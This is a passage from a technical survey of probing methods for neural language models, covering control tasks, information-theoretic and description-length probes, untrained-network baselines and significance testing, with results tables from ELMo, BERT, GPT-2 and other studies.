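Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a control that uses random labels. They probed ELMo using the Penn Treebank, a set of English sentences in which each token has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word type, in proportion to the real tags' frequencies, and gave it to every occurrence of that word. If "run" drew the adverb tag, it was labeled an adverb in every training and test sentence.

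The random tags have no relation to grammar, so knowledge of grammar doesn't help. A probe can only succeed by identifying the word from its representation and remembering the word's tag. Unlike shuffled labels, however, the tags stay the same in the test set, so memorising pays off. A probe with perfect memory reaches the ceiling

$$s + (1-s)\,c$$

where $s$ is the share of test tokens whose word type occurs in the training data and $c$ is the chance level for the rest. With $s = 0.97$ and $c = 0.12$, for example, the ceiling is 97.4%.

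The table shows development-set results for probes on ELMo's first contextual layer, with selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
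| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the larger probe with one hidden layer are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one can also memorise random tags for most words. The larger probe's 0.1-point lead is therefore weak evidence that the representation contains nonlinear information about grammar. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right. It could do this without memorising the whole vocabulary because a few frequent words account for a large share of all tokens.

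Dropout, which randomly sets values to zero during training, was then the most popular way to limit probes, but it hardly changed selectivity here. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity by 12 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for part of speech, because the probe needed fewer examples to learn the real tags than the random ones.

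Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of the two kinds of probe. The probe with a hidden layer was better at telling adjectives from nouns inside noun phrases, but it often mistook singular proper names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals. They suggest that it combined separate cues for proper names and plural endings into a distinction that the representation does not make.

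Their second task was to find, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically. For the control, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: it always attaches to itself, to the first token of the sentence, or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single weight matrix, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, for a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, but its table lists that figure for a bilinear probe with dropout.) A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7.

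Selectivity can be negative even when the representation contains information about syntax. Attaching a word to itself or to the end of the sentence is easy once the probe has identified the word, whereas finding its real grammatical parent depends on the rest of the sentence. Selectivity therefore depends on the difficulty of the control task as well as on memorisation, so its values are not comparable between tasks.

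### Comparing layers by selectivity

Earlier studies found that ELMo's first contextual layer gives slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks. They also tested a version of ELMo with trained word vectors but an untrained BiLSTM, the recurrent network that adds context by reading the sentence in both directions.

| Representation, linear probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
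|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained BiLSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe on layer 1 is 0.6 points more accurate than the probe on layer 2, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. The control accuracies suggest that probes can identify words more easily at layer 1, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. Layer 1's higher accuracy could therefore come from word identity and not from a better representation of grammar.

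A probe on layer 2 is only 0.3 points more accurate on the real task than a probe on the untrained BiLSTM, but it is about 10 points less accurate at memorising random tags. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on layer 2 must rely on properties that emerged in training, since they can't use word identity to the same extent, so the small gain in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that training added little.

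Selectivity alone does not establish that conclusion, though it is plausible. Layer 2 could have lost the exact identity of a word while keeping its most common tag. Random tags would then be hard to memorise and real tags easy to predict, so selectivity would be high even if the layer contained nothing about how the word is used in its sentence. Comparing the probe with a baseline that predicts tags from the word alone would test for this.

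### Control functions

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed such a comparison as part of a broader objection to control tasks. In their view, the goal of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a property $T$ and a representation $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the representation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains after. $H(T \mid R)$ is unknown, but a probe's expected cross-entropy (its average log loss on new data) is never below it, so a probe with lower expected cross-entropy gives a tighter estimate. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, and that there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding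 it.

Instead of randomising the labels, they change the representation with a control function $c$ and keep the real labels. Their control function replaces each contextual vector with a fixed vector for its word type, which may be random. The gain is the information that this step removes:

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

Processing a representation can't add information, so the true gain is never negative. Researchers estimate it by training one probe on the contextual vectors and another on the word vectors, then subtracting the first probe's log loss from the second's. The estimate can be negative if the first probe is further from its optimum than the second.

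For part of speech, BERT gave a higher information estimate than the control in only five of eleven languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, it did so in all eleven, but by at most 12%. Pimentel and colleagues infer that a word's part of speech is so unambiguous that the task reveals little about contextual representations. Their result fits Voita and Titov's ELMo figures, where accuracy rose only from 93.7% for context-free vectors to 97.5% for the first contextual layer.

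Pimentel and colleagues also prove an awkward consequence of their framework. If a network gives every sentence a different set of vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. This would be true even of an untrained network, so mutual information can't show what training achieved. Representations differ in how easily a limited probe can extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues accept that the field needs a formal definition of this. Their argument for the largest possible probe thus applies to a quantity that few probing studies aim to measure. The control function is useful even for someone who rejects that argument, because a probe on fixed word vectors is a sensible baseline under any metric.

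*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent ways of correcting a probe's log loss. In practice the two controls are not interchangeable, because a control task with random labels measures how easily a probe can memorise arbitrary facts about words, while fixed random word vectors measure how well the words alone predict the real labels.

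### Description length

Voita and Titov proposed a way to measure ease of extraction. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe predicts the labels well, she can use it to compress them. Bob doesn't have her probe, however, so the message must also contain enough information for him to reconstruct it. The message is short only if the rule connecting the representations to the labels is simple or can be learned by a probe from few examples.

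Their online code covers this cost without sending any weights. Alice sends a first block of $n_1$ labels uncompressed. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all $n$ labels:

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

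Here $K$ is the number of classes, $B$ is the number of blocks, $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the representation and label of item $j$, and $q_{b-1}$ is the probability that a probe trained on the first $b-1$ blocks gives to the label. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on, roughly doubling each time. If a probe learns quickly, the later blocks take few bits to send. Their alternative, the variational code, explicitly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights and led to the same conclusions.

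They applied the method to the control task of Hewitt and Liang, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, control tags (%) | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, control tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

Sending the labels without compression would take about 5,100 kilobits. At layer 1, the accuracies on real and random tags were less than 6 points apart, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits. The contrast is clearer at layer 0, where the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because a word always has the same random tag but can have several real ones. Selectivity was therefore negative, but the real tags still had a much shorter code because the probe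 could learn them with less data. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe sizes and found that the code lengths were stable across them, unlike the accuracies.

Of ELMo's two contextual layers, layer 1 gives a shorter description length for the real part-of-speech tags, but layer 2 has higher selectivity. These results are consistent because selectivity also rises when a layer makes words harder to identify. Description length on the real tags therefore shows more directly where part of speech is easiest to extract. It still depends on choices such as the kind of probe, the training procedure and the block sizes, so only description lengths from the same set-up are comparable.

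### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

Researchers often assume that the control score depends only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this by running the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with all its parameters randomly reset. The paper compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method, which trains a set of vectors to prepend to the input and has GPT-2 itself output the tag.

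| Method | Trained, real (%) | Trained, control (%) | Random, real (%) | Random, control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. From the trained network to the random one, it fell by 24 points for the MLP probe, 13 for the linear probe and 67 for prompting. The two checks also lead to opposite conclusions about prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained network, 19.8 points, which suggests that it memorises the most, but on the random network it does little better than always giving the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least by itself.

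This result undermines the use of selectivity to rank probing methods, but not the layer comparison in ELMo, which relies on the same fact that control accuracy varies with how easily a probe can identify words. Training does not always make words easier to identify. ELMo's untrained BiLSTM had a higher control accuracy than the trained layers, whereas the random GPT-2 had a lower one than the trained model. One likely reason for the difference is that Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights. Which weights are randomised also affects results on real tasks, which is one reason untrained networks can be surprisingly strong baselines.

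### Position-based controls

Control tasks were designed around repeated words, but the same idea works for anything else that recurs in training and test data. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, applied it to position. They had two language models solve problems from 25 tasks step by step, then inserted the hidden state at each token of this reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled the state "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" otherwise. A linear probe on the states predicted this label for new questions with an average AUROC of 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

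States from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score above 0.5 by detecting only a state's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe to measure this.

The origin control gives each position one random label, the same for all questions, while keeping the overall share of recovering states. It mirrors the word-level control task, with positions in place of word types. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so each position keeps its true success rate but the labels no longer depend on the question.

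| Model | Real labels (AUROC) | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the states contain information about position and that the probe can, to some extent, use it to learn arbitrary labels. The within-position control shows that this information helps very little with the real labels. The within-position control corresponds to a position-conditional baseline and is the better estimate of how much of the probe's score position explains. The real probes beat it in every task for both models, but on one task about judging causes, Qwen's probe scored only 0.524 and beat it by just 0.042.

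The two controls do not rule out every shortcut. The states from easier questions may recover the answer more often at every position. Shuffling labels across questions removes these differences from the control, so a probe that detects easy questions would still beat it. Shuffling labels within each question's own reasoning would test for this shortcut. The control probes also reuse the penalty chosen for the real probe, and might have scored somewhat higher with a penalty chosen for them.

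### Random labels and attention probes

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used random labels to check an attention probe, which is more expressive than a linear probe. They studied how early in its reasoning DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) settles on an answer to a multiple-choice question. The probe learns how to weight and combine the activations of all tokens so far, and predicts which of the four options the model will finally choose. At its best layer, it was 87.98% accurate on new questions, averaged over all points in the reasoning. A linear probe on single tokens reached only 31.85%, and an attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.24%. Chance was about 28%.

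Boppana and colleagues take the random-label result as evidence that the attention probe reads out information rather than computing the answer itself. But here too a probe of any capacity would score at chance, so the result is evidence only against leakage. Random labels could distinguish reading out an answer from computing one only if they followed a rule that carries over to the test questions.

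The comparison of layers is more informative. The attention probes succeeded from about layer 20 on and did much worse below it, even though the lower layers also contain the words of the question and the reasoning. If the probes could compute the answers from the words alone, they should have succeeded at the lower layers too, unless the words are much harder to use in the form they take there.

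## Untrained networks as a baseline

An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained network under study, but some or all of its weights are random. A researcher runs the same inputs through both networks, trains the same kind of probe on each one's activations and compares the scores. Unlike random vectors or shuffled labels, an untrained network preserves the connection between the input and the property, so its probe can use the words, their order and whatever the architecture computes from them without training. The amount by which the trained network outscores this baseline is the part of its score due to training.

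The baseline is often high. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) tested probes on an image network before and after it learned to recognise handwritten digits, and found that the first layers were already useful before training.

### Why random weights preserve information

Suppose a layer multiplies a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers by a random matrix $W$ and outputs $D$ numbers. If $D$ is at least $d$, the matrix almost certainly loses nothing, because another matrix $W^{+}$ reverses it. For any probe weights $w$,

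$$w^\top x = (w^\top W^{+})(Wx)$$

so a linear probe on the output can make exactly the same predictions as any linear probe on the input. It may need larger weights to do so, which means that a probe with a penalty on weight size can lose some accuracy.

If $D$ is smaller than $d$, the matrix loses information, but usually not much. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that a suitable random projection roughly preserves the distances between points, so classes that were far apart stay far apart. For example, about 1,600 dimensions are enough to keep all squared distances among 1,000 points within 20% of their original values, however many dimensions the points had before.

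Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, such as setting negative numbers to zero. This can make a linear probe more accurate, since classes that overlap in a few dimensions are often easier to separate after a nonlinear mapping into many. Wieting and Kiela (2019) relied on this in *No Training Required*, where they multiplied 300-number word vectors by a random matrix to get 4,096 numbers per word, then pooled the results over each sentence. Accuracy at classifying questions by type rose from 81.5% with the pooled original vectors to 88.8%. The larger dimension alone can't explain the gain, because averaging the projected vectors gives the same result as projecting the average, which adds no new information for a linear probe. The gain must come from the nonlinear options they also tried, such as taking the maximum over words instead of the average, or from the probe being easier to train.

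In a transformer, residual connections also carry the embedding through every layer. Random layers add their own output to the embedding, which makes it harder to decode but doesn't remove it.

Many researchers then average the activations over the tokens of a text. At the embedding layer, this average is a summary of the word counts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_{w_t} = \sum_{v} \frac{c_v}{T}\, e_v$$

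Here $T$ is the length of the text, $w_t$ is its $t$-th word, $e_v$ is the embedding of word $v$, and $c_v$ is the number of times that word occurs. A linear probe with weight vector $w$, applied to the average embedding, gives each word a score, $w^\top e_v$, and averages the scores. For sentiment, it only has to give words like "wonderful" high scores and words like "boring" low ones. If a random network preserves the embeddings reasonably well, a probe can do nearly the same at any layer.

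Unlike random embeddings, trained embeddings give similar words similar vectors, which helps a probe with words missing from its training data. When Wieting and Kiela randomised the word vectors as well as the encoder, the best score fell by an average of 5.4 points over ten tasks. It fell by 9.3 points on a sentiment task but only 0.9 on recognising paraphrases, where a probe can succeed by checking whether the same words occur in both sentences.

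Untrained networks can also preserve some word order. A recurrent network multiplies its state by the same matrix at every step, so the input from a word five steps ago has been multiplied more times than the input from a word two steps ago. Even if the matrix is random, the state therefore keeps some information about each word's position.

### What to randomise

"Untrained" can refer to several baselines, which differ in how much they keep of the trained network.

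| What is random | What remains from training | What a lead of the trained network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Nothing | Training made the property easier to decode, in the embeddings or above them |
| All layers above the embeddings | The word vectors | The trained layers add something to the word vectors |
| One layer | All the other layers | That layer contributes |
| A rotation of one layer's activations | All information and all distances | The property lines up with individual activations |
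| Nothing, but the weights come from an early checkpoint | Training up to that point | Later training added something |

Randomising every weight is the most common choice, but a trained network could outperform that baseline solely because its word embeddings are better. To support a claim about what the layers compute, a researcher should keep the trained embeddings and randomise the other weights.

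The effect of randomising a single layer can be hard to interpret, because the layers above it then receive input unlike any they received in training. A drop in their scores may reflect this disruption as well as the loss of whatever the randomised layer computed.

Randomly rotating the activations does not provide a meaningful baseline for an ordinary linear probe. For probe weights $w$, activations $h$ and a rotation $Q$, $(Qw)^\top(Qh) = w^\top h$, and $Qw$ has the same norm as $w$. A probe trained with the usual penalty on squared weights therefore has the same accuracy before and after the rotation. Rotations are useful for testing claims about single neurons, because they spread each neuron's activity over many others.

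The scale of the random weights also affects the baseline. Wieting and Kiela compared six ways of initialising a random LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Five of them averaged between 80.8 and 82.3 over the ten tasks. The sixth drew weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, much larger than usual, and averaged 69.4. Using it as the baseline would make the gain from training look about 12 points larger than using any of the others.

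*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) is a good example of what to report. It keeps the trained input embeddings and the final normalisation, and draws the matrices inside the layers from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. It sets the normalisation gains to 1 and the biases to 0. It varies $\sigma$, with 0.02 as the usual default, and also runs a version with random gains and biases.

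Another option is to give each random matrix the mean and variance of the trained matrix it replaces, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Trained weights can be much larger than they were at initialisation, so without this step a difference between the networks could be due to scale alone.

### Untrained sentence encoders

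Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, probed sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into one vector. They built ten tasks with 100,000 training sentences each and included untrained encoders that kept pre-trained word vectors. The table compares trained and untrained versions of an LSTM that reads in both directions and takes the maximum over all positions, along with a plain average of the word vectors. The trained version learned to translate English into French.

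| Task | Majority guess (%) | Averaged word vectors (%) | Untrained LSTM (%) | Trained LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, 6 ranges | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Top-level sentence structure | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Two adjacent words swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
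| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Number of the object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| One word replaced by another | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Two clauses in reverse order | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |

The trained network seems to encode a lot about tense when its probe is compared with guessing, but the probe scores only 0.3 points higher than one trained on the untrained network. Conneau and colleagues had kept probes from memorizing the tense of each main verb form by making sure that no form occurred in both training and test sentences. But in 95.2% of the test sentences, the tense of the main verb is also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe can get the answer from the other verbs.

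Training lowered the probe's accuracy at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained from 88.8% on the untrained network to 58.3%. On the other nine tasks, the probe scored an average of 4.9 points higher on the trained network.

These leads depend on the architecture. An untrained convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words instead of reading in sequence, did worse than the averaged word vectors on six of the ten tasks. It scored 47.5% on sentence structure, and training it on the same translation task raised this to 77.6%. That gain of 30 points is three times the LSTM's, although the trained LSTM is still more accurate. A large lead over an untrained network can therefore reflect how poorly the architecture does before training. Using the averaged word vectors as a second baseline guards against mistaking such a lead for a strong result.

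The word-replacement result is suspicious because detecting that someone has replaced "ploy" with "spoonful" requires information about which words make sense together, and random weights can't provide it. Conneau and colleagues suggested that the architecture has some other built-in bias. Wieting and Kiela later measured 49.7% accuracy for a random LSTM on this task, which is no better than guessing.

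Padding is a likely reason for the difference. Software pads shorter sentences with zeros to process them in batches. If the encoder includes these zeros when it takes the maximum, every feature that is negative throughout a padded sentence becomes zero, so a sentence's vector depends on the other sentences in its batch. Wieting and Kiela found that an earlier encoder by Conneau's group had this fault, and that it could leak the labels. In one set of product reviews, the fault affected 59% of the examples, and 82% of those were positive. Wieting and Kiela did not test whether padding caused the word-replacement result, and they used a linear probe where Conneau and colleagues used an MLP. However, Conneau's untrained LSTM scored only 51.1% when it used its last state instead of the maximum, which fits the padding explanation. If an untrained network succeeds at a task it should be unable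 to do, the procedure may be faulty.

Wieting and Kiela's main comparison used practical tasks such as sentiment and paraphrase detection. They fixed the padding and gave every encoder the same kind of linear classifier. On average, the best of three random encoders scored 1.7 points below InferSent, an encoder trained on hundreds of thousands of labeled sentence pairs. It scored 0.4 points above SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train but used older word vectors. Wieting and Kiela concluded that most of these systems' power came from the word vectors. In their probing tests, the trained encoders had the clearest advantage on tasks that depend on word order.

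They also recommend giving the baseline as many dimensions as the trained encoder. A probe on 4,096 dimensions has far more weights than one on 300, so comparing a large encoder with an average of low-dimensional word vectors partly measures the difference in probe size.

### How the gap depends on the probe's training data

Zhang and Bowman (2018) showed in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does* that the same untrained network can look strong or weak depending on how many labeled examples the probe gets. They used MLP probes with 1,000 hidden units to predict part of speech (45 tags) and CCG supertags (1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with the words around it) from two-layer LSTMs. The untrained network had random word vectors and layers.

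With all the training data, the untrained network scored only about 3 points below the best trained model in part-of-speech tagging and 8 points below it in supertagging. The best model was a pair of language models, one forward and one backward. The table gives accuracies for the first layer above the embeddings, with the language models trained on 63 million sentences. The last column gives the accuracy of assigning each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

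| Task | Share of probe data | Untrained (%) | Language models (%) | Most frequent tag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 93.7 | 96.7 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 90.5 | 96.0 | 88.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 85.4 | 93.0 | 71.6 |
| Supertags | 10% | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| Supertags | 1% | 60.9 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

With 1% of the data, the gap in part-of-speech accuracy grew from 3 points to 20, and the untrained network fell below the most-frequent-tag baseline on both tasks. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was memorising combinations of neighbouring words together with their tags, which takes many examples because most combinations are rare.

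They tested this by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from the activations at a given position. Probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any trained network. The untrained networks' activations therefore contain what a probe would need to memorise word combinations, and the trained networks' better tagging can't be due to better recall of the surrounding words. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks support this, since probes memorised random tags more easily from their untrained LSTM than from ELMo's trained layers.

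Results from the embedding layer also support this explanation. With a fixed random vector for each word, the probe scored 90.2% on part of speech, almost the same as the most-frequent-tag baseline. It scored 3.5 points higher one layer up in the untrained network, and that gain must come from the neighbouring words that the random LSTM mixed in.

A trained network can also do worse than an untrained one. When the probe was trained on all its data, the best autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input sentence) reached 93.1% on part of speech, slightly below the untrained network. With 1% of the data, most of the autoencoders did better than the untrained network. A claim that training did or didn't help with a property is therefore incomplete without the size of the probe's training set.

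Voita and Titov reached a similar conclusion with description length, which is short when a probe learns from few examples. They replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random orthonormal matrices. Earlier work had found probes on random models surprisingly accurate, but the description lengths for trained and random representations differed widely. Description length summarises results across training sizes in one number, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a training size.

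The architecture can also affect how results vary across layers. In the untrained LSTM, part-of-speech accuracy was 93.7% at the first layer and 90.5% at the second. Researchers had earlier found the same order in trained translation models and might have attributed it to what those models had learned.

### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so by chance it found some whose signal significantly predicted the emotional situations.

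*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) applies the term "dead salmon artefact" to neural networks. Such an artefact occurs when an analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. To demonstrate this, Méloux and colleagues ran 300 film-review sentences through a copy of BERT with fully random weights and compared its activations with each sentence's sentiment. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a simple probe had better than trivial accuracy.

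A correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations, but not a probe result that is far above chance because the input words are informative. For such cases, Méloux and colleagues propose a test that derives its null distribution from random networks. The researcher reinitialises the network many times, trains a new probe on each copy, and counts how many copies score at least as high as the trained network. The researcher then calculates the p-value from that count, using the same formula as in a permutation test. Méloux and colleagues used 100 random copies in each of three experiments, with ten-fold cross-validation.

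| Property | Network | What was random | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences | BERT | The whole network | No layer distinguishable from the random copies |
| Part of speech in 500 sentences | BERT | The whole network | Only the middle layers above the random copies |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | All layers above the embeddings | Final layers about 25 standard deviations above the random copies |

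For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT scored well above guessing, but none scored significantly above the random copies. At the 5% level, this means for each trained layer, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well. The trained network's advantage grew towards the later layers, however, so a larger set of sentences might have given a different result.

For part of speech, accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Accuracy in the other layers was also far above the majority baseline, but it was not significantly better than the null from the random copies.

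For places, the probes predicted coordinates from the activations on the tokens of each place name. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, so the word vectors already contain rough information about location. In the networks with random layers, the $R^2$ fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above that.

The comparison with random layers can't by itself establish Méloux and colleagues' conclusion that the model learns to encode space beyond what is in its embeddings. Random layers make the embeddings harder to decode, so a trained layer that only preserved them would keep an $R^2$ of 0.45 and could still be many standard deviations above a null centred on 0.38. The trained layers must also score higher than the embeddings to show that they add spatial information in a form a linear probe can use.

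A distance of 25 standard deviations may also not be a large effect. If the standard deviation of $R^2$ across the random networks were 0.004, for instance, 25 standard deviations would be a difference of 0.10. The difference in $R^2$ is more informative than the number of standard deviations.

### What a null result means

A property can still be present in a trained layer's activations if the layer doesn't beat the random networks. The probe decoded sentiment from BERT with better than chance accuracy, and its accuracy on random copies doesn't change that. The comparison only suggests that the probe could have done as well without BERT's training. The revised paper makes this point about part of speech, much of which can be decoded linearly from the token embeddings and remains decodable after they pass through random layers.

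A trained network may also use information even when a probe on its layers does not beat the untrained baseline. For example, a model that classifies reviews by adding up positive and negative words would rely only on information that a random network also preserves. A sentiment probe on its layers might therefore do no better than the baseline, although sentiment determines the model's output.

A null result can also depend on how much training data the probe has. Zhang and Bowman's gap grew from 3 points to 20 when the probe had less data. The trained BERT might have had a clearer lead if Méloux and colleagues had used fewer training sentences. If a probe can decode a property almost perfectly from the words alone, a trained network can't do much better than an untrained one, so it is better to test a property that the words alone don't determine.

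Taken literally, the null hypothesis is that the trained network is another draw from the same distribution as the untrained ones, which nobody believes. The test is informative only because it compares probe scores, and a significant difference in scores can still have an uninteresting cause. For example, if trained activations are on a larger scale, the same regularisation penalty constrains the probe less. Standardising the activations and choosing the penalty separately for each network removes this difference.

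### Variation between networks and between test sets

The null distribution describes only how much the score varies between random networks on one fixed set of test items. The score can vary by a very different amount with new items. Zhang and Bowman ran two untrained networks with different random weights. With all the probe data, the networks' first-layer accuracies differed by only 0.1 points on either task.

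In the invented example of 200 sentences, suppose that the researcher makes 100 untrained copies, which average 62% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Layer 8 of the trained network, at 66%, is 2.7 standard deviations above that average and would beat nearly all 100 copies, so its p-value would be about 0.01. But it gets only 8 more sentences right than an average copy. If layer 8 and that copy disagreed on 62 sentences, with layer 8 right on 35 and the copy right on 27, the paired test would give a p-value of about 0.19. Layer 8's lead could therefore disappear on another 200 sentences, even though it is unusually large on these.

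Researchers can handle both kinds of variation simply by comparing the networks sentence by sentence. They score the trained network's probe 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtract the share of random copies whose probes are right. The average of these differences is the trained network's lead. If the sentences are independent, the standard error of the lead is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of sentences. With 100 copies, the variation between random networks hardly affects the average.

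A single random copy is enough only if the gap between its score and the trained model's is large. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for readable features in the raw dimensions of language models, used one random copy each of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Mistral model. The random copies had AUC scores of 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models. The paper attributes the random copies' scores above 0.50 to similarities between input embeddings that pass through the random projections. A gap of 0.16 or more is unlikely to depend on the random seed, but checking this would require more than one copy.

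None of these methods accounts for variation between training runs. Repeating the same training could produce a network with a different lead over the untrained baseline. Measuring this variation requires several trained networks, each from a separate run.

### The baseline in the invented example

The table repeats the trained network's accuracy at each layer and subtracts the 62% that the untrained copy reaches at all of them.

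| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network (%) | 54 | 56 | 55 | 58 | 61 | 63 | 62 | 66 | 69 | 71 | 70 | 68 |
| Lead over chance (points) | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 16 | 19 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Lead over untrained copy (points) | −8 | −6 | −7 | −4 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

A binomial test against chance, run on each layer separately, is significant from layer 4 on, so a researcher who used only this baseline might report that the network starts to represent the property there. But in layers 1 to 7, probes on the trained network do negligibly better than probes on the untrained copy. Their lead reaches 4 points at layer 8 and peaks at 9 points at layer 10.

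The values in layers 1 to 5 are probably negative because training made the relevant words harder for this probe to read out, as it did in the LSTM that was probed for which of 1,000 words its sentence contained. They don't mean that these layers contain less information than an untrained network. The later layers get all their information from the earlier ones, so the property must still be present in the earlier layers in some form.

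### A normalised gain

A lead of 9 points means little without knowing how large it could have been. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, put the gain on a scale by adding an upper reference point, the score after fine-tuning, which means training the whole network on the task:

$$E = \frac{\text{trained} - \text{random}}{\text{fully fine-tuned} - \text{random}}$$

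Here "trained" is the score of a probe on the pre-trained network with its layers frozen. A value of 0 means pre-training is no better than random weights, and 1 means it is as good as fine-tuning.

One study trained four small language models on Wikipedia text and tested whether the models represent who did what to whom. Given a sentence and a question such as "Who took a walk?", a probe had to mark the answer in the sentence. The scores are F1 values for the overlap between the marked text and the correct answer, averaged over five runs.

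| Parameters above the embeddings | Random | Pre-trained | Fully fine-tuned | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 0.60 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.51 |
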